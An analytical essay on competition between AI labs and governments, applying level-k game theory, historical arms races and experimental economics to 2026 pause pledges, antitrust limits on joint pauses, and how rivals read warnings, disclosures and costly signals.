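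Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", a remark that Smith (2020) finds enigmatic in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. The encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* interprets the remark to mean that Richardson left out strategic calculation to get a crude model that he could solve and others could improve, not because he thought such calculation was irrelevant.

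A level-1 player who expects the rival to repeat its last move behaves in much the same way. Suppose the two labs in the earlier example with complements start from a standstill, and each year they respond to the rival's speed in the previous year. This is Richardson's model in yearly steps, with *k* at 0.6, *a* at 1 and *g* at 20. The labs' speeds in the first three years are the same as those that level-1, level-2 and level-3 labs chose in that example when they assumed an unthinking rival would be idle. So labs that never think past level 1 take several years to reach the speed that fully strategic labs would choose at the start.

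A country can follow Richardson's equations without thinking at level 1. Smith notes that the economist Michael Intriligator derived similar equations from the best strategies in a nuclear war. A bureaucracy that follows a rule of thumb could also behave as the equations describe.

The equations also have a mixed record. Richardson found support in how the two European alliances' military spending grew from 1908 to 1914, but Smith points out that spending could have grown this way if each country had responded only to its own arms industry. Later studies found limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in spending data. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

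### Tirpitz and the British reply

Historical documents sometimes show what leaders expected their rivals to do, which spending figures don't. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office from 1897, explained his reasoning unusually clearly. Navy laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to a large battle fleet. Tirpitz didn't expect it to equal Britain's fleet, and thought it only had to be strong enough to leave Britain too weak to face France and Russia, even if Britain won. He expected Britain to see this, avoid a war and treat Germany with more respect.

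Tirpitz was predicting how Britain, his rival, would think about what France and Russia might do. He also foresaw that Britain might attack the fleet before it was ready, and wanted German diplomacy to stay quiet in the meantime.

Tirpitz underestimated Britain's ability to change the situation. Britain came to terms with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, partly for colonial reasons, and brought battleships home from distant stations. It also built faster, ordering eight of the new dreadnought battleships in 1909 after a panic about German construction. The historian Paul Kennedy has criticized Tirpitz's plan for discounting such responses. Tirpitz could have expected at least one of them, because Britain already had a known policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Smith cites this policy as a historical example of the kind of reaction Richardson described.

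Poor foresight explains the plan of 1900 better than it explains Germany's later decisions. The British reply was clear by 1908, and Germany responded by building even faster. Another historian, Volker Berghahn, argues that the fleet had a domestic purpose from the start: to rally the middle classes behind the monarchy and weaken parliament's hold over the budget. The navy laws fixed the size of the fleet and a schedule for replacing ships, which made it hard for parliament to cut the fleet and harder for Germany to slow down when the plan failed. Tirpitz seems to have misjudged Britain first and then had institutional reasons not to correct the mistake.

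### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials and politicians feared that it would soon be far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958, intelligence analysts estimated that it could have 500 of them within about three or four years. By September 1961, using photographs from spy satellites, analysts had lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

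The early figure was largely a forecast of what Soviet factories could produce at full capacity. In level-k terms, American planners treated the Soviet Union as a level-0 rival that would build as fast as it could. The Soviet leadership instead built only a few of its clumsy first missiles while it waited for better ones. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass production made the error easier.

Missing information explains most of this. A fully strategic government that couldn't see Soviet missile sites might also have built more missiles as insurance. But missing information doesn't explain why the missile gap remained a political issue for so long. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of secret spy flights that he was unwilling to discuss publicly. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and the historian Christopher Preble has described how useful it was to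 him and to supporters of higher military spending. Kennedy's administration expanded the missile programs anyway, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Soviet plans. He also described an action-reaction process in which each side's precautions provoked the other's. American planners had prepared for a Soviet buildup that wasn't happening, and their preparations probably helped to cause the later Soviet buildup. By about the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range land-based missiles.

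Labs and governments could repeat this mistake by estimating a rival's progress from the number of chips it owns. Its chips limit how fast it can go, but they are weak evidence of the pace it has chosen.

### Racing against a German bomb

The Allied atomic bomb project began largely from fear that Germany would build a bomb first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists knew how capable their former colleagues were. But in 1942, German army officials concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, as the historian Mark Walker has shown, and the work continued on a much smaller scale.

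The Allies' race against a German bomb project that had mostly stopped is poor evidence of shallow reasoning. The Allies had little reliable information, and a German bomb would have been so disastrous that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. Their project was also secret, so going faster could not have provoked Germany. German scientists made the opposite mistake of assuming they were ahead, which is why several captured physicists at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

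The American atomic bomb project continued after its original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had gone. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. By then the bomb had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening the American position toward the Soviet Union. Officials who had spent about $2 billion in secret also wanted a result that would justify the spending.

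American leaders underestimated the Soviet response to the atomic bomb. Niels Bohr had warned Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 that secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, but they needed only four. After Bohr's warning, the leaders could hardly have overlooked the possibility of a Soviet response. They either doubted it would come quickly or thought secrecy was worth the risk.

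In all three races, leaders misjudged a rival, but only Tirpitz's plan clearly depended on overlooking how the rival would respond to it. These cases are famous because they went badly or dramatically, so they can't show how often leaders get such judgments right.

### Experts playing the AI race

No AI race has finished yet, so some researchers study how leaders might behave in one by having people act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens.

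Companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams stole one another's secrets, and blocs formed along national lines. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, and a losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination, but governments usually had to impose agreements, and deception was common even then.

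If real leaders behaved like this, a lab or state that planned only to finish first would overlook its rival's most important response. But the games don't show whether the winning players failed to foresee an attack or expected one and thought the risk worth taking, because the researchers don't report forecasts that would distinguish the two.

Role play is weak evidence for other reasons. Players lose nothing if their country is destroyed. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, so they may have been acting out arguments they already knew. American players also had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which raises doubts about how well anyone portrayed the Chinese leadership.

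The facilitators' influence is a bigger problem. Three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and wrote up what they remembered. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators steered the stories, and one purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. The sessions are useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out, such as theft or a military strike, but not for estimating how likely those moves are.

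### Planning for an opponent who makes mistakes

Security planners have to act without knowing how well an opponent reasons. In a security game, a defender chooses how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has watched the patrols chooses which target to attack. Suppose a single patrol can guard either a ferry or a pier, and an attack succeeds only if its target is unguarded. If an attack on the ferry succeeds, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 5. For the pier, the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains 4.

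The defender should guard the ferry just over 56% of the time against a fully strategic attacker, who then slightly prefers the pier. The defender's average loss is only 1.1. But an attacker who follows a quantal response with λ = 1 often makes small mistakes, and choosing the ferry is only slightly worse than choosing the pier. This attacker therefore chooses the ferry about half the time, and the average loss rises to 2.8. If the defender guards the ferry 80% of the time instead, the average loss is about 1.6 against either kind of attacker.

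The best plan against a perfectly rational opponent can be fragile, because it gives that opponent barely enough reason to do what the planner wants. An AI agreement that made compliance only slightly better than cheating would have the same weakness.

The US Coast Guard has scheduled patrols with PROTECT, a system that assumes attackers make noisy choices of this kind, and it has helped to protect ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. Its developers report in *AI for Social Impact* (2020) that patrols became less predictable. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port after it began using PROTECT, with no extra boats or crews. The patrols may have been catching more, but an increase in crime would have produced the same figures. Terrorist attacks on ferries are too rare for either result to show whether PROTECT models attackers correctly.

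## Promises to slow down and whether rivals respond

A lab that wants its rivals to slow down can offer to do the same. The offer changes a rival's choice only if the rival notices it, believes it and works out how to respond. How many steps ahead the rival has to think depends on whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

### A pause that a rival can see

In the stag hunt, Lab B does best to pause once it has seen Lab A pause, because pausing together is worth 4 to B and racing while A pauses is worth only 3. B doesn't need to know how A reasons, so even a level-1 lab would pause.

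Lab A races if it reasons at level 1, because it expects B to flip a coin whatever B sees, but pauses at level 2, because it expects B to respond sensibly to a pause. One extra step of reasoning is therefore enough to avoid the race when the first lab's choice is visible. When both labs choose at once and level-0 labs flip coins, they race however many extra steps they reason.

In practice, B would probably rely on an evaluator's report, which could be wrong. The economist Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that even slight doubt about the first move can destroy the advantage of moving first. Suppose the evaluator is right 99% of the time, but B is certain that A is racing. If the evaluator reports a pause, B dismisses the report as an error and races. A expects this, so it races too, just as B believed.

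In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability* (2000), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Bagwell's prediction that the first mover's advantage would vanish. In their experiment, one player moved first and the other received a signal about that move. The signal's accuracy differed across three versions of the experiment. Among experienced players, they found no support for the prediction.

A level-1 lab wouldn't fall into Bagwell's trap either. It starts out believing there is a 50% chance that A has paused, so it acts on any report that is right more than two thirds of the time. A level-2 lab in the cognitive hierarchy, with an average depth of 1.5, is harder to persuade. It expects 40% of labs to flip a coin and 60% to race, so it starts out believing there is only a 20% chance that A has paused. A report that is right 90% of the time raises this to 69%, just above the two thirds it needs.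 One that is right 85% of the time raises it only to 59%, and the lab races. Evaluators may therefore need to be more reliable to persuade a lab that thinks further ahead.

### A promise with a condition

In the prisoner's dilemma, B responds to an unconditional pause by racing. To change that, A has to make its choice depend on B's by promising to pause if B pauses and race if B races. B then has to choose between a mutual pause worth 3 and a mutual race worth 2.

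A conditional promise from A works only if B foresees how A will respond to B's move. A level-1 lab expects A to be equally likely to race or pause whatever it does, so it races. A lab that correctly expects A to pause will also race if it assumes A will pause regardless. Managers like those in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, who seldom considered how competitors would react to their moves, could read and believe a conditional promise without realizing that the rival's choice depends on theirs.

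B also has to trust A. B can expect A to race if B does, because racing is A's best reply. But once B has paused, A gets 4 by breaking its word and 3 by keeping it, so B should pause only if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. In the stag hunt, B only needs to think A is more likely than not to keep its word, and A has no reason to break it once B has paused.

Two labs can also make the same conditional promise and keep racing without either breaking it. If each has promised to pause when the other does, they keep their promises by pausing together, but also by racing on while each waits for the other. For both to pause, one of them has to go first, or they have to agree on a date.

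### Experiments on talk and binding offers

A lab gives up less by promising to pause than by pausing, so a promise should be less convincing. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that even in some stag hunts, a promise to cooperate may reveal nothing about what a player will do. In the labs' stag hunt, a lab that plans to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival also races, so it wants its rival to pause. A lab would therefore promise to pause whether or not it planned to.

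Tore Ellingsen and Robert Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (2010), analyzed games in which players reason at different levels and tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. Their paper is theoretical, but its logic applies easily to the two labs. A level-1 lab expects its rival to ignore the message, so it races and says so. A level-2 lab expects its rival to believe the message, so it promises to pause and keeps its word, because a mutual pause is worth 4 and a successful lie only 3. A level-1 listener believes the promise because it thinks the speaker is an unthinking player with no motive to lie. Labs that reason only a step or two ahead could reach a pause that Aumann's more suspicious players might miss. Ellingsen and Östling also found games in which communication makes coordination harder.

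Russell Cooper and colleagues tested non-binding messages in an experimental stag hunt in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). Without messages, players almost never reached the better equilibrium. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could. Talk can therefore help a great deal when players want to match each other.

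Promises are less likely to change behavior in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt, although many people do keep conditional promises that cost them money. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked students how much they would pay into a common fund for each amount the others might pay on average. Half would pay more if the others did, and about a third would pay nothing whatever the others did. For the first group, the game is closer to a stag hunt than the monetary payoffs alone would imply. But a lab can't tell from a promise which kind of person runs its rival, and boards and investors may limit what that person can do.

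Some experiments remove the need for trust by making offers binding. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018), Philipp Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler let each player offer to contribute if at least a chosen number of players did so in total, then carried out the offers under the rules of the experiment. Players contributed more than in a version where each simply decided whether to give. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (2021), Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels found that groups cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied to everyone than when each member made a separate one.

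Pledges that nobody enforces do worse. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the approach of the Paris climate agreement in *An Experimental Investigation into "Pledge and Review" in Climate Negotiations* (2016). Reviewing one another's pledges affected what players promised more than what they contributed. AI labs are closer to this case, because no outside body can stop a lab's training run when a rival meets the terms of the lab's offer.

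When players interact repeatedly, they may keep promises that no one enforces, but Dustin Tingley found an exception in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). In his experiment, players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. A player who is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later, so the other may prefer a wasteful conflict now. Wasteful outcomes became more common when further rounds were more likely. A leading lab has a similar problem if a pause would let its rival catch up. The longer it expects the contest to last, the more it loses by letting the rival negotiate from a stronger position.

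### What the labs have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 contained the best-known promise to pause. The company would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version of the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly toward catastrophe. The second allowed the company to lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

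On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise and changed its rule for future safeguards. Under the old rule, it began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals lacked similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules lead to much the same behavior when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing. When it doesn't, which it concedes will often be the case, the new rule favors carrying on where the old one favored caution. If two labs both follow the new rule, each could wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen its safeguards first.

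The policy still contains promises that don't depend on rivals. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a risk report every three to six months. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly more effective and costs about the same. This promise is also conditional, but it rewards a rival for adopting a better safeguard first.

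The 2023 promise probably never influenced a rival's plans. According to GovAI's analysis, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, but Anthropic had already seemed unlikely to actually pause. Rivals who agreed had no reason to prepare for one. Anthropic gives another reason for the change. A company that would lose a lot by pausing at a given threshold is tempted not to admit that it has reached it. Any promise that depends on a lab reporting on itself has this weakness.

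Later statements in 2026 committed the labs to less than the headlines suggested. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June statement, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the employees' July statement. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports how Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk replied to Amodei's September essay.

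| | Promised without a condition | Proposed or promised if others act |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Nothing | Expects to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably do |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing | Asks Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown |
| Amodei, September | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Limits on the pace of progress, first among democracies and then worldwide |
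| Altman, September | Access for outside evaluators | Agrees on the need to "pace the frontier", without terms |
| Musk, September | Nothing | Says that "Dario is right", without terms |

According to the June statement, a good agreement would require several leading labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left all of this open, so a rival that wanted to accept the offer wouldn't have known what to do. Anthropic also worded the offer cautiously, writing "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

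Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not yet ask any company to slow down, so it was not an offer from one company to another. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

In September there was something closer to a visible first move. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman soon called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, as Huamani and Chan reported. One would expect this response in a stag hunt. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down, and public alarm was already high because an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning, so Altman might have agreed even if he had no interest in matching a slowdown. Musk's endorsement is even weaker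 evidence that rivals would match one, because he promised nothing and, as Berkowitz notes, Anthropic is a major customer for his data centers.

In November, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on the company's opinion, not on its rivals. They can't observe that opinion, so they have little way to know whether Anthropic is close to stopping.

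Labs may decline to pause for reasons other than distrust of their rivals. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow, but Amodei writes that a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If other leaders agreed with him, they would not have paused even if every rival had reliably promised to do so.

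### Whether one lab should pause first

In the autumn of 2026, people worried about AI began to argue over whether a lab should stop on its own. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies are morally obliged to stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Alexander prefers a global pause but wants to keep a backup, Plan C, in case that fails. Under Plan C, the most safety-minded labs stay ahead and then pause together shortly before AI becomes superintelligent. They spend their lead on alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and release their system just before a less careful rival overtakes them. A safety-minded lab that stops now would give up the lead that this plan depends on.

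Irving replied that Alexander had chosen a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped research on new capabilities. It defines the pause in its own terms, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if other labs don't join. He also rejected the claim that companies would necessarily find it easier to agree to a conditional pause.

The conditional promise does look easier on paper. It binds a lab only if its rivals stop, so a lab willing to pause alone should also be willing to sign it. Irving's objection concerns what happens after signing, when someone at the company has to decide whether the rivals have really stopped, and whether they stopped because of the promise. In the earlier example, an evaluator's favorable report left a level-2 lab 69% sure that its rival had paused. Pausing is the better choice in game-theoretic terms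 at 69%, but it is hard to imagine a board canceling a training run worth billions on that basis. Anthropic's difficulty in knowing whether its own conditions hold supports Irving's objection.

His plan still has part of this problem, because a lab that has paused and must resume if nobody follows also has to judge whether anyone has followed. A rival might delay one model, or announce a pause with a looser definition. This evidence would be just as ambiguous, though it would come later. The advantage is that rivals will have seen an actual pause by then, and the lab can compare what they did before and after it.

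The 18-month race in Gan's example can be treated as 13 six-week rounds with the stag hunt's payoffs. A lab that pauses alone in the first round gets 0 instead of 2. If its rival then joins, each lab gets 4 in each of the other 12 rounds. If not, the lab resumes and each gets 2 per round. By this rough calculation, the trial pause is worth making if the rival is more than about 8% likely to join, so the two men need to disagree about whether the chance is that high.

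Now suppose that losing six weeks leaves the lab permanently behind, so that it gets only 1.5 in each later round of racing. The rival then has to be at least 27% likely to join. Alexander's argument depends on this lasting loss being large, while Irving's depends on it being small compared with the chance of a response. Amodei seems closer to Alexander. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, but the gaps between labs are in fact small.

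Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a rival would join a pause, but it probably depends on how the lab describes the pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that expects the pause to continue whatever it does will race and collect 4 in every round, so a lab that follows the simpler advice to stop whatever happens gives it no reason to join. If the rival understands that the pause will end unless it joins, racing earns it 4 once and then 2 in each later round, while joining earns it 3 in every round. The plan to resume therefore matters as much as the pause, and the lab should announce both together.

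A different weakness of Plan C is that rivals can't see it. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that in practice the plan amounts to racing to beat the bad guys. Until the final months, a lab that intends to pause behaves just like a lab that doesn't. A rival that responds to what it sees will race, and one that thinks further ahead may wonder why a lab would stop when it is closest to winning. Alexander could answer that Plan C doesn't need the less careful rivals to cooperate. But the plan still needs the safety-minded labs to trust one another when each has the most to gain from breaking the agreement.

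Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who writes about AI, is less sure that anyone has to choose between the global pause and the backup plan. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Alexander's point that the pause may fail and that many of the good outcomes would then come from the backup plan. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help both plans on balance.

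Governments could make the same kind of conditional first move. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Like Irving's plan, this would require judging the rival's intentions from ambiguous evidence, and a government that had spent political capital on the pause might be slow to admit that the pause had failed.

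### Whether the law allows a joint pause

American antitrust law complicates the choice because it treats a pause by one company very differently from an agreement between several. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn competitors' agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as such an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

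He applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, which then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself, high if the labs sign an agreement, and somewhere in between if each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor. Notification, verification and penalties would help rivals believe the promise, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

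Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2004, Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a call how it would end a price war. It would stop fighting for its rival's customers, watch how the rival responded, and go back to cutting prices if the rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis of inviting collusion, although it didn't allege that the rival had agreed. A lab that promises to limit its output if others do has a much better reason, but its offer has the same structure.

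Labs had raised the problem before the 2026 pledges. Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support. Altman told reporters that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of anything a lab can do alone. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The law gives careful lawyers a reason to advise against the binding agreements that worked best in experiments, but it doesn't explain why a lab hasn't paused by itself.

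This favors Irving's kind of pause, since a lab can start one without consulting its rivals. Congress could also provide a narrow exemption, perhaps modeled on the one for companies that share information about cyberattacks, as Lawfare suggested in March. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified danger thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also reduce labs' need to trust one another if the penalty for racing was larger than the gain. But he considers it the least likely option in the near term, and it would not bind labs in China.

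## How rivals read warnings, disclosures and silence

Labs and governments rarely see a rival pause, so they have to judge one another's intentions from essays, test results and gaps in what others publish. Their conclusions depend on how far they think through a rival's reasons for publishing or withholding information.

### Warnings from a rival

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. When two players' interests are directly opposed, such a message can't carry information in equilibrium, as Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational*, so the receiver ignores it. If it did carry information, the receiver would use it against the sender, who would do better to send something uninformative.

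But real enemies do fool each other. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an invasion at Calais, and then landed in Normandy. Equilibrium theory can't easily explain why the Germans believed the deception. Nor does it explain why the Allies didn't pretend to target Normandy and attack Calais, which was the more valuable target if undefended.

In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) mixed fully strategic players with level-k players. His level-0 senders tell the truth and his level-0 receivers believe what they hear. If fully strategic players are common, messages don't affect the outcome. If they are rare, a fully strategic sender uses whichever message fools the most common kind of level-k receiver, then goes after the smaller prize. Crawford found no sensible equilibrium in which it goes after the larger one. A fully strategic receiver may also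 defend the wrong place, but only because it is choosing the best response to a population of mostly simpler senders.

Labs are not enemies in this sense, since they share an interest in avoiding a disaster. Suppose a lab knows how dangerous the next generation of AI is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and wants its rival to act as though the danger were one point higher. A level-1 lab expects the rival to believe it, so it adds a point. A rival that expects this subtracts a point, a level-2 lab adds two to compensate, and so on. If the true danger is 3, the rival acts on these numbers:

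| | Rival believes the warning | Rival subtracts 1 | Rival subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest lab says 3** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Level-1 lab says 4** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Level-2 lab says 5** | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The rival judges the danger correctly only if its suspicion matches the lab's exaggeration. An honest lab would therefore have to exaggerate to make a suspicious rival understand the truth. Fully strategic players would communicate much less. In their most informative equilibrium, the rival learns only whether the danger is 1 or higher.

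Crawford describes an experiment in which Joseph Tao-yi Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer had people play this game. When both players wanted the same number, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When senders wanted receivers to choose a number one or two points above the true one, they exaggerated, but less than in equilibrium, and receivers trusted them more than they should have. With a gap of two points, receivers ignore the message and choose 3 in the only equilibrium. In the experiment, senders who saw higher numbers still tended to report higher ones.

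Hongbin Cai and Wang had found the same pattern in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), where senders saw one of five numbers between 1 and 9. When senders' and receivers' interests differed substantially, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on them more, than equilibrium predicts. A dislike of lying could explain the senders' behavior, but not why receivers trusted the messages more than was warranted.

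Unlike strangers in an experiment, rival labs have a history with each other, but a good record is less reassuring than it looks. Crawford mentions a model by Joel Sobel in which an enemy builds a reputation by telling the truth, then lies once a lie is valuable enough. Years of honest reports about minor incidents would therefore be weak evidence that a lab would keep a promise to stop just short of superintelligence.

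Warnings also reach voters, who can't study each sender closely. *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-receiver Games* (Landi and Colucci, 2006) models receivers who decide by majority rule and may not be fully strategic. Every equilibrium in which players don't randomize is consistent with a sender misleading the receivers.

### What silence reveals

Suppose a lab scores its new model's safety from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), with every score equally likely. It can publish the true score or say nothing, but it can't lie, and it wants readers to think the model is safe. A lab with a 5 publishes. Readers who realize this expect a silent lab to have a score between 1 and 4, or 2.5 on average, so a lab with a 4 does better to publish too. The same argument applies to a 3 and then a 2. Only a lab with a 1 stays silent, so readers take silence to mean a 1.

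This result, called unraveling, requires readers to think several steps ahead. A reader who treats silent labs as a random sample guesses 3, so labs with a 1 or a 2 gain by saying nothing. A reader who anticipates this guesses 1.5, and a lab with a 2 would then rather publish.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested a game of this kind, also with numbers from 1 to 5, in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders disclosed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many receivers guessed too high when the number was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted these guesses quite accurately, so withholding a low number was often sensible.

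Film studios face a similar choice when they decide whether to show a film to critics before it opens. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films. Films withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than their quality and other characteristics would predict, and their audiences tended to be disappointed. The advantage did not appear in foreign markets or rentals, where reviews were available by the time people chose. This makes it harder to argue that the withheld films simply had some hidden appeal. But studios withheld far fewer weak films than they should have if they understood their audiences, so they may have overestimated how suspicious moviegoers would be of withheld films.

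A lab has better reasons for silence than a studio does, because publishing can help competitors or criminals. Suppose half of all labs must withhold their scores for such reasons, whatever the scores are. In equilibrium, labs that could publish but scored 1 or 2 also stay silent, and a fully strategic reader estimates a silent lab's score at about 2.6. Silence is still bad news, since the average lab scores 3, but it no longer proves that a lab has the lowest score.

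Partial disclosure raises the same question. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

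A reader who thinks every figure between 1 and 2 is equally likely would guess 1.5. A reader who considers why Anthropic chose 2 as the ceiling would guess higher, because a company at 1.3 could have ruled out 1.5 as well. The second guess would have been closer to the private figure. The inference is still uncertain, because 2 is a natural number to compare with, and Anthropic may have had an unrelated reason for using it.

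### Signals that cost something

A sincere lab can try to prove itself with a costly signal. Suppose any lab gains 10 if its rivals believe it is careful. A careful lab that admits inspectors loses 4 to disruption. A careless lab loses the same 4, plus another 8 when the inspectors publish what they find. Admitting inspectors would therefore leave a careful lab 6 better off and a careless lab 2 worse off, so fully strategic rivals can conclude that a lab that does so is careful.

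Inviting inspectors shows that a lab is careful only if rivals ask what a careless lab would have done. A credulous rival believes a press release, so neither a careful lab nor a careless one has reason to pay for inspectors. A level-1 rival who thinks labs invite inspectors at random learns nothing from the invitation, so the careful lab spends 4 for no benefit.

The evidence on how real receivers read costly signals is mixed. Kai Quek's experimental study *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) found that senders and receivers treated them differently. A lab therefore can't assume that its rivals will find a sacrifice as convincing as its own managers do.

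In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon surveyed 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament about an imaginary international dispute. Public threats and military mobilization both led them to see a country as more determined. A public threat makes backing down embarrassing, while mobilization costs money whatever happens next.

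Leaders respond to costly signals, but they differed considerably in how credible they found them. These differences followed their general views on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. Two officials could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same pause by a rival, even if neither skipped a step of reasoning.

### How people read the September call

Rivals and commentators read Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown in at least four ways. Altman and Musk publicly endorsed it as a serious proposal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called it a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic", as Berkowitz reported. David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, objected that the labs were already free to slow down. China's state-run Global Times presented the call as an attempt to contain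 the country.

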